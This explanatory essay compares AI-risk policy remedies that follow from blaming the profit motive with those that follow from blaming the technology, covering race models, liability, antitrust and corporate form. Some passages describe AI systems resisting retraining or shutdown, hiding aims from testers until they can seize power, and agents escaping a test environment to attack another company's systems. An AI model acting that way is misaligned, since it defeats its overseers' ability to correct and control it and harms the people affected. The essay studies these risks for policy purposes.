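# Policy remedies for AI risk: what follows from blaming profit and what follows from blaming the technology

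## Two explanations of AI risk and the remedies each implies

Policy remedies for AI risk are the laws, taxes, ownership rules and treaties that governments could use to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. These catastrophes range from a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help to human extinction. Most proposals target a few frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

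People who take such a catastrophe seriously disagree about what would cause it. The profit-centred diagnosis is that the danger comes mainly from firms that seek profit while other people bear the costs. Economists call such costs externalities, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours. The technical diagnosis is that the danger comes mainly from a gap in knowledge. Nobody has a reliable way to make a very capable AI system behave as its developers intend, or to verify that it will.

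The disagreement matters because each explanation leads to different laws. People who blame profit will want to break up the largest companies, rewrite their charters, tax their gains or put AI under public ownership. Licences, compulsory testing and caps on compute, the computing power used to train and run a model, will appeal more to those who blame the technology. A legislature that picks the wrong cause could pass a tough law and leave the danger largely unchanged.

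### Blaming profit

In 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the profit-centred diagnosis its slogan. He said on Ezra Klein's podcast that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and he thought the same of most fears about technology, because people are afraid of how capitalism will use it against them. NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, a notice from an institute at the University of Notre Dame, reports that he was responding to the question of whether to fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI. His answer moved the discussion from what machines might do to who controls them.

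Portside's *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* reprints a column in which Klein returned to the remark, using the rush to put chatbots into search engines as his example. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told him that the systems were terribly suited to search because they are trained to produce things that look like facts. Klein argued that companies put them there anyway because search advertising makes so much money. He also added, as Chiang had not, that there is plenty to fear when the state controls technology, too.

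The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give a fuller and more recent statement in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), which divides AI's problems into two kinds. Models that mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks have technological problems. Who gets the benefits, who pays for the electricity and whether publishers lose their revenue depend on incentives in a capitalist system. Their example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four doctors. Market incentives determine which happens, since the software is the same in both cases.

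They therefore want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI development, and governments to tax profits adequately, redistribute the proceeds and enforce antitrust law strongly. They also want corporations to owe a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) to stakeholders beyond their majority shareholders. They admit that none of these reforms is specific to AI. They say the goal should be to steer the technology, not to slow its improvement or deployment, and they offer Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions, as proof that AI can be developed differently.

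They then criticise the other camp's proposals to pause AI research, halt data centre construction and have the federal government screen frontier models. They see all three as the same mistake, a technical answer to a largely social problem. They add that Chinese developers, with their government's endorsement, have succeeded with open-weight frontier models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They think this shows that national secrecy about AI and any pledge to scale back are futile.

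Parts of this argument hold up well. Nothing in the technology forces a company to retrain constantly at the largest possible scale, or to run a model on every web search. The case against pauses is much weaker, because a remedy can work without addressing the motive behind the harm. A speed limit slows the driver who is late for work as well as the one who likes going fast. Similarly, a law that stopped the largest training runs would stop them whether the motive was greed or curiosity. The line between commercial and technological problems is also less clear than it looks. Schneier and Sanders classify chatbots' flattery of their users as technological, but they explain it by the developers' choice to train models that please people, which sounds a lot like a commercial decision.

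They also do not discuss the case the other camp fears most, in which a developer loses control of the system it has built. A puzzled commenter on the essay pointed out that Schneier had praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that case, so one person can evidently hold both worries.

Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* offers a purer version of the diagnosis. He argues that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it works as intended, because it will amplify existing trends, above all the concentration of capital. No one would have to act maliciously for this to happen. If he is right, completely solving the technical problem would not reduce this danger.

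### Blaming the technology

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, argues instead that even a complete reform of ownership would leave the danger in place. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the reasoning, which concerns superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

Developers build a modern AI system by designing a learning algorithm, which adjusts a neural network until the network's outputs score well. They do not design the network part by part, and nobody can tell by inspecting it why it makes a given choice. Training rewards behaviour, and many different inner aims can produce the behaviour it rewards. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes and gave them a craving for sweet and fatty food. The craving helped them do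 so at first, but no longer reliably did once people invented junk food. In AI, the result is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend.

Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system but more dangerous in one that can complete long, difficult tasks. Such a system has to be good at getting around obstacles, and an attempt to retrain it or switch it off is an obstacle to whatever it is pursuing. Testing cannot rule out this danger, because a capable system with bad aims would have reason to behave well until it had a real chance to seize power, and nobody can safely give it such a chance as a test.

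None of these steps involves money, so MIRI can say that the outcome is the same "whether it's built by a private company or by a military", and whether under a democracy or a dictatorship. In a shorter statement, MIRI likewise refers to "any nation or group" that builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

MIRI's researchers doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would find working solutions, because too few experts can tell a good proposal from a fatal one, and the people making proposals have strong incentives to deceive themselves and regulators. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It also wants governments to prepare an "off switch" by identifying the relevant projects, tracking the hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites.

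MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at more than 90%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said 10% over the next 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another, and MIRI quotes both figures. All these estimates are judgements with no measurement behind them. Experiments support parts of the argument. MIRI cites "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which a model with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations, which shows that a model can conceal an aim from its testers. But the researchers had planted the aim, so the experiment is no evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

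MIRI also criticises the companies harshly. It says industry work on the problem often seems to be a fig leaf against regulation. It notes that OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence safety team ten months after announcing it, and that the team's leader, Jan Leike, complained of cut corners and too few resources. A supporter of MIRI can therefore accept much of what critics of the profit motive say about how companies behave. The two diagnoses differ on what would happen if a conscientious public body with no shareholders took over all frontier AI. The profit-centred diagnosis implies that most of the danger would go away, while the technical diagnosis implies that most of it would remain.

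In the economics paper *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, where its goals fit those of society, including everyone the system affects. They illustrate each failure with an invented developer. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is driving political polarisation, and carries on. Better engineering would help Ted because his program doesn't do what he intended. It would not fix the harm in Mark's case, since his system already does what he wants, so Korinek and Balwit look to governance to settle the conflict between his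 goals and everyone else's.

In those terms, MIRI fears Ted's problem in a system too powerful to correct, and Schneier and Sanders fear Mark's. A developer could have either problem, both or neither. The two can also compound each other. If Ted's program harms people who had no say in its release, his engineering failure is also an externality, and he may have spent too little on preventing it for the reason that critics of profit give.

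Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, even if individual systems were aligned. His example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-behaved model would refuse, but the refusal is fragile. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an existing open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen also suspects that much alignment work makes things worse by speeding up progress towards dangerous capabilities. Schneier and Sanders count cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, among the attractive alternatives to the American companies' approach, but Nielsen's argument implies that releasing them spreads the danger.

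### States, firms and the race between them

"Can Humanity Survive AI?", a cover story by the journalist Garrison Lovely in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, reduced the conflict over AI to capitalism versus humanity. Lovely spent five months on the debates over extinction and the economics of AI development for the story, according to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter, Obsolete. Readers of the article debated in some detail whether public builders would be safer than private ones, which is partly a question for historians.

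One reader agreed that competition makes safety harder but did not think the problem was specific to capitalism. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, and it built nuclear and biological weapons. By this reader's figures, it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development in 1980 than the United States, Japan or Germany. It also handled dangerous technology no more safely than capitalist countries did. The reader cited the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl and the 1979 escape of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The reader added that China's government pushes AI for security, control and growth, reasons that have little to do with free-market competition.

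Lovely granted part of this. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build human-level AI. But Lovely thought that states and firms weigh different things. A firm can raise its profits dramatically by automating labour, which gives it a strong incentive to continue. A government has to balance growth and military advantage against stability, popular support and its standing abroad, and AI that helps with some of these may damage the others. Governments are also more likely to pay to reduce a danger to the public, while firms tend to pass the cost on. He pointed out that the leading AI developers are all corporations.

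Another reader supported him, arguing that capitalism probably does advance AI faster because private ownership rewards people for accumulating computing hardware, while officials in a planned economy would gain little personally from doing so. This reader, though, mostly counted the faster progress in capitalism's favour. The first reader accepted the argument but thought the difference was too small for the economic system to be the main concern.

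The Soviet accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl happened without pressure from shareholders, so removing the profit motive is not enough to produce caution. These cases do not prove that a state would pursue superintelligence as hard as a company does, and on that narrower point Lovely's reply still holds. But military advantage is one of the interests he lists, and a government that believes it is behind a rival may let that interest outweigh the others.

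Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work to avoid falling behind a rival firm or state. As an explanation of AI risk, it overlaps with both blaming profit and blaming the technology. Markets produce race pressure, but it also depends on the technology, because nobody would fall behind by making a system safe if doing so were quick and cheap. It would also persist after the end of capitalism, since ministries and state laboratories compete for budgets and prestige too.

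Race pressure also limits what good intentions can do. MIRI notes that a cautious project that stops does nothing to prevent an incautious one from pressing ahead. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign page for a march on Washington, applies this to countries. The organisers call for an international treaty because a ban in one country would leave development going on elsewhere. Schneier and Sanders make nearly the same observation about China but conclude that pledges of restraint are futile. Which of them is right depends on whether the major powers could agree on limits and check one another's compliance, which can't be determined from either diagnosis alone.

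The campaign page calls the contest a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race gains something, but if MIRI is right, the winner of this one dies along with everybody else. A competitor who believed that would have no reason to race. The race therefore continues partly because the competitors do not believe it, and better evidence about the technology could reduce the pressure to race, though it might not remove it. A competitor who puts the danger at 10% and expects its rival to go ahead regardless may decide that stopping would forfeit the prize and barely reduce the risk.

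### What better incentives can do

An example with invented figures shows where the two diagnoses differ. A developer spends s billion dollars on safety. The chance of catastrophe is f + 0.09e^(−s), and a catastrophe would do $1,000bn of damage, of which the developer expects to pay a share λ.

The term 0.09e^(−s) is the part of the risk that spending on known safety measures can reduce. It starts at 9%, and each further billion removes about 63% of what is left. The residual risk, f, is the chance of catastrophe that remains however much the developer spends on those measures.

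The developer chooses s to make its own total cost as small as possible, that is, to minimise

s + 1,000λ(f + 0.09e^(−s)).

The developer keeps spending until one more dollar of safety saves it one dollar of expected damages. That happens when 90λe^(−s) = 1, or s = ln(90λ). A developer that expects to pay 5% of the damage (λ = 0.05) spends about $1.5bn, while one that expects to pay all of it (λ = 1) spends about $4.5bn. The residual risk does not appear in the formula because spending does not change it.

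If f is 1%, making the developer fully responsible cuts the danger from 3% to 1.1%, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. If f is 10%, the same reform cuts it from 12% to 10.1%. The developer reacts in the same way and the danger again falls by 1.9 percentage points, but five-sixths of it remains. The share of the danger that an incentive remedy can remove by making developers more careful therefore depends on f. A critic of profit who expects such remedies to remove most of the danger is assuming that f is small, whereas MIRI thinks it is enormous for superintelligence.

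Carefulness is only half of it, however. Care is how cautiously a developer builds a system, and activity is whether and how much it builds. A developer that has to pay for the damage may spend more on safety, or it may drop the project. In the example it goes ahead only if its expected gain exceeds the safety spending plus its share of the expected damage:

| Residual risk f | Share of damage λ | Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Gain needed to go ahead |
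|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | $1.5bn | 3% | $3.0bn |
| 1% | 1 | $4.5bn | 1.1% | $15.5bn |
| 10% | 0.05 | $1.5bn | 12% | $7.5bn |
| 10% | 1 | $4.5bn | 10.1% | $105.5bn |

If the developer expects to gain $50bn and pays only 5% of the damage, it builds whether f is 1% or 10%. If it pays for all the damage, it builds when f is 1% but gives up when f is 10%. An incentive can therefore have a large effect on whether the developer builds in the same situation where it has little effect on how much care the developer takes. This is awkward for Schneier and Sanders, who want companies to bear more of their costs but do not want AI to slow down. If activity does not change, the incentive can work only through care, which cannot reduce f.

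The incentive approach still relies on the developer's own estimate of f. If the true figure is 10% but the developer believes it is 1%, full responsibility will not stop the project, because the developer expects costs of $15.5bn against a gain of $50bn. The true expected damage is $101bn. On the technical diagnosis, nobody can measure f well, so mistakes of this size are likely. Licensing, which bars anyone from training or releasing a model until a public authority approves it, replaces the developer's estimate with the authority's. The authority may be just as wrong, but it would not gain $50bn by approving the project.

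Sorting the main remedies by what they change gives the following picture:

| Remedy | Diagnosis behind it | Effect on care | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Profit | Indirect, through race pressure | No direct limit |
| New duties for company directors | Profit | Directors may weigh harm to outsiders more heavily | Directors may turn a project down, but need not |
| Charges for energy and environmental costs | Profit | None on catastrophic risk | Makes building and running large models dearer |
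| Windfall tax (on profits far above the normal return) | Profit | Little | May shrink the prize for winning |
| Public ownership | Profit | Depends on the government's aims | Depends on the government's aims |
| Licensing | Technical | The authority can demand safeguards | The authority can refuse |
| Mandatory evaluations | Technical | Reveal some dangers before release | None, unless a bad result blocks the model |
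| Compute limits and construction moratoria | Technical | Little | Cap or delay the largest projects |
| International ban on superintelligence | Technical | None needed if it holds | Stops the most dangerous projects |
| Liability for damage | Both | Raises λ | Raises λ, so some projects stop paying |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Both | Spread knowledge of failures | None directly |

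Most of the profit-centred remedies change who makes decisions or who collects the money, so they affect catastrophic risk only indirectly. The technical remedies directly change how AI systems are built, but they do not address Butterick's worry, since a system could pass every test and still concentrate wealth.

At the start of December 2026, the United States had not settled on any of these remedies. Congress had many AI bills before it, including several rival measures on chip exports and the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting and might advance without her Republican co-author. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unfinished bills will lapse when the old Congress ends, but members can reintroduce them,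 and from January Democrats will control which bills advance.

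## Antitrust action: breaking up AI companies or letting them cooperate

Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing. People who blame AI risk on profit want stricter enforcement, because a few large firms control most frontier AI. Some people who blame the technology itself want an exemption, because the law may forbid AI developers from agreeing to slow down.

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share antitrust enforcement. They can sue to block a merger or partnership that would weaken competition, ask a court to restrain or split up an illegal monopoly, and sue rivals that agree not to compete. State governments and customers can bring antitrust suits too.

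Judges have recently avoided break-ups. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising technology markets, but in September 2026 she refused to make it sell its ad exchange. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she instead ordered Google to work with an open industry system and let publishers take their data elsewhere. The judge in a separate case over Google's search monopoly had also chosen rules of conduct over a break-up, ordering the company to share some search data with competitors, including AI companies, according to CNA's *Trump's AI plan supports antitrust enforcement, DOJ official says*. These remedies make it easier for rivals to enter a market without breaking up the dominant company.

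### Why frontier AI tends towards monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is very expensive, but serving another customer costs very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $1bn and each answer costs a tenth of a cent. A company that sells 100 billion answers spends 1.1 cents on each. If two companies split those sales and each trains its own model, each spends 2.1 cents per answer. A bigger company can therefore legally undercut a smaller one. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff also keep newcomers out, and early leaders have an advantage.

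Vipra and Korinek see several dangers in this. Customers who can't easily switch have little power to demand a better product. If thousands of businesses build on the same model, they all inherit its errors, and its owner could ruin them by withdrawing access. A company with so much at stake also has a strong reason to lobby the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

Their remedy has two parts. Antitrust authorities should keep the market contestable, meaning that newcomers have a realistic chance of entering it, by scrutinising mergers, exclusive deals and prices set below cost to drive out competitors. Regulators should also hold the leading developers to standards for safety, privacy and reliability, much as they regulate public utilities, because competition alone will not enforce those standards.

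Vipra and Korinek would break companies up only as a last resort, and by function, as the American authorities did with the telephone company AT&T. For example, a government could forbid investors in a frontier developer from also investing in computing power or search engines. (Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund bill also has a clause on separating businesses.) They think splitting one developer into several competing ones would make less sense, because the costs that produced the first giant would soon produce another.

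The market has not become a monopoly so far. Three years after Vipra and Korinek's paper, customers sued four of the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of colluding. That fits the paper's more cautious forecast of a single producer or a small number. Vipra and Korinek also expected fierce competition behind the frontier, partly from open models. But even a handful of companies can leave customers with little choice, so the argument for safety standards doesn't depend on a monopoly.

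### How more rivals can make a race more dangerous

The standard argument that competition itself is dangerous comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

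The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, ranging from 0 if it doesn't care who succeeds to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Every team therefore picks the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

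- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at se/μ = 1/n. The equilibrium is therefore

s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

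Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team's own caution then has less effect on the outcome, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same. A large μ makes the race safer because differences in skill then decide who wins, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

If a team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses safety s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, safety depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It does better to accept defeat, worth s(1 − e), as long as the leader keeps s at or below Δ/e. A leader with a narrow advantage therefore has to take large risks.

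With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams, more enmity between them and more information all increase the danger. Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. But when μ and enmity (e) are both low, it can be safer for each team to know everyone's capability than to know only its own.

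Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, pursue joint projects, share discoveries or agree to move away from the equilibrium together. Most of these are things an antitrust lawyer would investigate. Shareholdings that worry competition authorities could also help in this model. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic, so it profits if either succeeds, which should lower the enmity between them.

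The result depends on assumptions that may not hold, and in one case in the paper, adding teams lowers the risk. When μ is 6, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more competitors.

Precautions might also help a team win. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work well in the real world. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a commercial version of this argument in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the antitrust dispute. He says developers have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. If so, more competition would mean more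 safety. This is plausible for faults that customers can see, but it offers little protection against the kind of system MIRI fears, which behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out residual risk, since a team in their model can reach total safety by going slowly enough. In reality, merging every team into one might stop skimping on safety but would leave any residual risk in place. The model also leaves out time. Someone always builds the AI, so in the model delaying every team by five years would not change the result, even if researchers used those years to make AI safer.

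Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are only illustrations. But the model shows that splitting a developer can increase the danger even if every resulting company would rather avoid a disaster.

### Whether a break-up would slow AI down

A break-up might still make AI safer if it slowed development. According to Vipra and Korinek, a few large companies earning monopoly profits can spend more on bigger models than many small companies with thin margins, and can use their buying power to corner the supply of chips and talent. Splitting them up would reduce these advantages.

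The leading independent developers, however, rely on investors rather than monopoly profits. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, says the company lost between $10bn and $15bn from 2021 to 2025 and that OpenAI was on track to lose about $14bn in 2026. Some of the investors covering these losses have very profitable older businesses. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from aicentral, points out that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. A rule against cloud companies owning AI developers would therefore cut off capital more directly than splitting a developer in two.

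Such a rule would have hurt AI companies more a few years ago. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), so it no longer depends on a few technology companies for money. Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, might lose more from a separation, but it could presumably sell shares too.

Antitrust cases are also slow. In the advertising case, the remedy came more than a year after the ruling against Google, which plans to appeal. A break-up could add competitors and pressure to race as soon as it took effect, while any shortage of capital might only be temporary. Anyone who wants slower development would do better to limit it directly. The case for breaking up AI companies is stronger if the goal is to limit their political and economic power.

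### Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to let AI companies cooperate rather than break them up. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work was falling behind. He cited a July incident in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

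Amodei proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work permanently inside their companies, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, and that governments then seek agreement with undemocratic countries, including China. The coordination between developers raises the antitrust problem. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, developers could agree that a model with some dangerous ability must pass certain safety checks before they develop it further. They could also limit the compute they use for training or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and suggested that governments mediate the coordination or waive antitrust restrictions.

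Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, endorsed the essay the same day. Current and former antitrust officials were much less keen, according to replies collected in a legal briefing on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from newcomers. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products and made no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that companies didn't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law already allowed genuine collaboration on safety.

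Khan's answer works better for products on sale than for the incident Amodei described, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test. Kanter's answer is right about making an individual product safe, but it doesn't help a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He and Khan come from opposite political camps, but both distrusted the companies' request for special treatment. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

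Stanley Woodward, who then ran the antitrust division, was more open to the idea. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he was considering updating the government's guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, and that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, though none had asked for one. Two days earlier, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had said that the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety.

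Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, however, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This was a bigger request than the narrow waiver people had attributed to Amodei in September.

### What rivals may agree on under current law

Lehane's airline comparison fits some kinds of cooperation but not others. If one developer discovers a way to trick models into helping with a cyberattack, it can warn its competitors without affecting how they compete. But if developers agree on when to release their next models, they limit what customers can buy.

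Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are "per se" offences, which courts condemn without hearing any justification.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could fall into that group because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A good motive may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in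 favour of competition. A court might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but few company lawyers would want to test that in a trial where the plaintiffs could win triple damages.

Felstead analyzes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and much higher if the companies sign an agreement. An intermediate version, in which each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still halts another's work. To work, a pause needs firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating, but all of these help to prove that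 an illegal agreement exists.

Some lawyers are more optimistic. In Clubic's report, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project, would protect such agreements. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down. He says delayed releases would have looked like a side effect if the companies had emphasised joint safety protocols. Lawrence's argument seems strongest when delays result from joint safety work, as Bergmayer describes, because a bare promise to train fewer models has no joint project to support.

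The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of some joint projects. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture face only single damages rather than the usual triple damages. A shared safety laboratory could qualify, but an agreement to slow AI development is hard to describe as joint research. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore says that the act only partly protects such agreements.

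In the 2014 cybersecurity guidance Woodward mentioned, the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could normally share technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. They contrasted this with sensitive information about prices, output, costs or business plans. An AI version could cover newly discovered weaknesses, incident reports and attempts at misuse, but would not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development.

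Even work on shared safety standards can go wrong. Clubic describes a group of carmakers that cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers could likewise agree not to exceed a shared minimum standard or, as Vipra and Korinek warn, to evaluate one another leniently. Security work can also exclude competitors. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's Mythos model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but only consortium members received access to Mythos Preview, according to aicentral.

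Companies have little official advice on how far they can cooperate. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The antitrust agencies began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Justice Department does not appear to have issued guidance on AI safety since Woodward's remarks. Antitrust experts were still asking for it on 17 November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the Chamber, a business lobby. Most of them opposed an antitrust exemption, and one recalled that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several thought the department could simply tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

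Guidance would not solve the whole problem, because it limits only the agencies, and private plaintiffs could still sue. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing the four American developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. Their complaint cites the essay and other executives' public support for it. Endorsing an essay falls well short of agreeing to limit production, but the suit shows why a cautious company might avoid even lawful cooperation.

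### Why the two diagnoses conflict here

If profit is to blame, a waiver would give more power to the companies causing the problem. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses Anthropic of the familiar strategy of adopting a costly rule and then asking the government to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new ones. The worry is reasonable, and licensing raises it too. But a company can benefit from a rule that also makes people safer, so its motive for proposing the rule does not settle whether the rule is good.

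For someone who blames the technology, strict antitrust enforcement could block a slowdown that every developer would accept if the others did. How much an antitrust waiver would achieve depends on what the companies want. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a recent model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two competitors. In one outcome, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so permission to make a binding agreement would help them. In another, both would rather race, and permission would change nothing.

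Felstead points out that a law requiring companies to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring. Amodei had written in September that regulation was the most effective way to slow development, because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. In a second essay on 30 November, he set out principles for such legislation. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, one would prevent developers from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own, and it had already postponed the first stage of training its next model until January. Neither step needs a waiver, because a company may slow its own work without permission.

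If Congress limited how fast companies could develop AI, antitrust enforcers could encourage new competitors, because the limit would apply to them too. Inspectors would still have more companies to check, and critics would still have to check that the rules did not favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Until Congress acts, though, stricter antitrust enforcement may create more developers while making it harder for them to slow down together.

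## Limits on corporate form: nonprofits, profit caps and public benefit corporations

Antitrust law affects how many companies build frontier AI. Other profit-centred remedies would change who runs each company, in the hope that a board with less reason to pursue profit will take fewer risks with other people's safety.

A corporation's board of directors hires the chief executive and has the final say on major decisions. Corporate form, meaning the company's legal type and its charter, determines who chooses the directors, whose interests they may weigh and who can sue them. In an ordinary American corporation, the answer to all three is mostly the shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Directors therefore have strong reasons to put shareholders' financial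 interests first.

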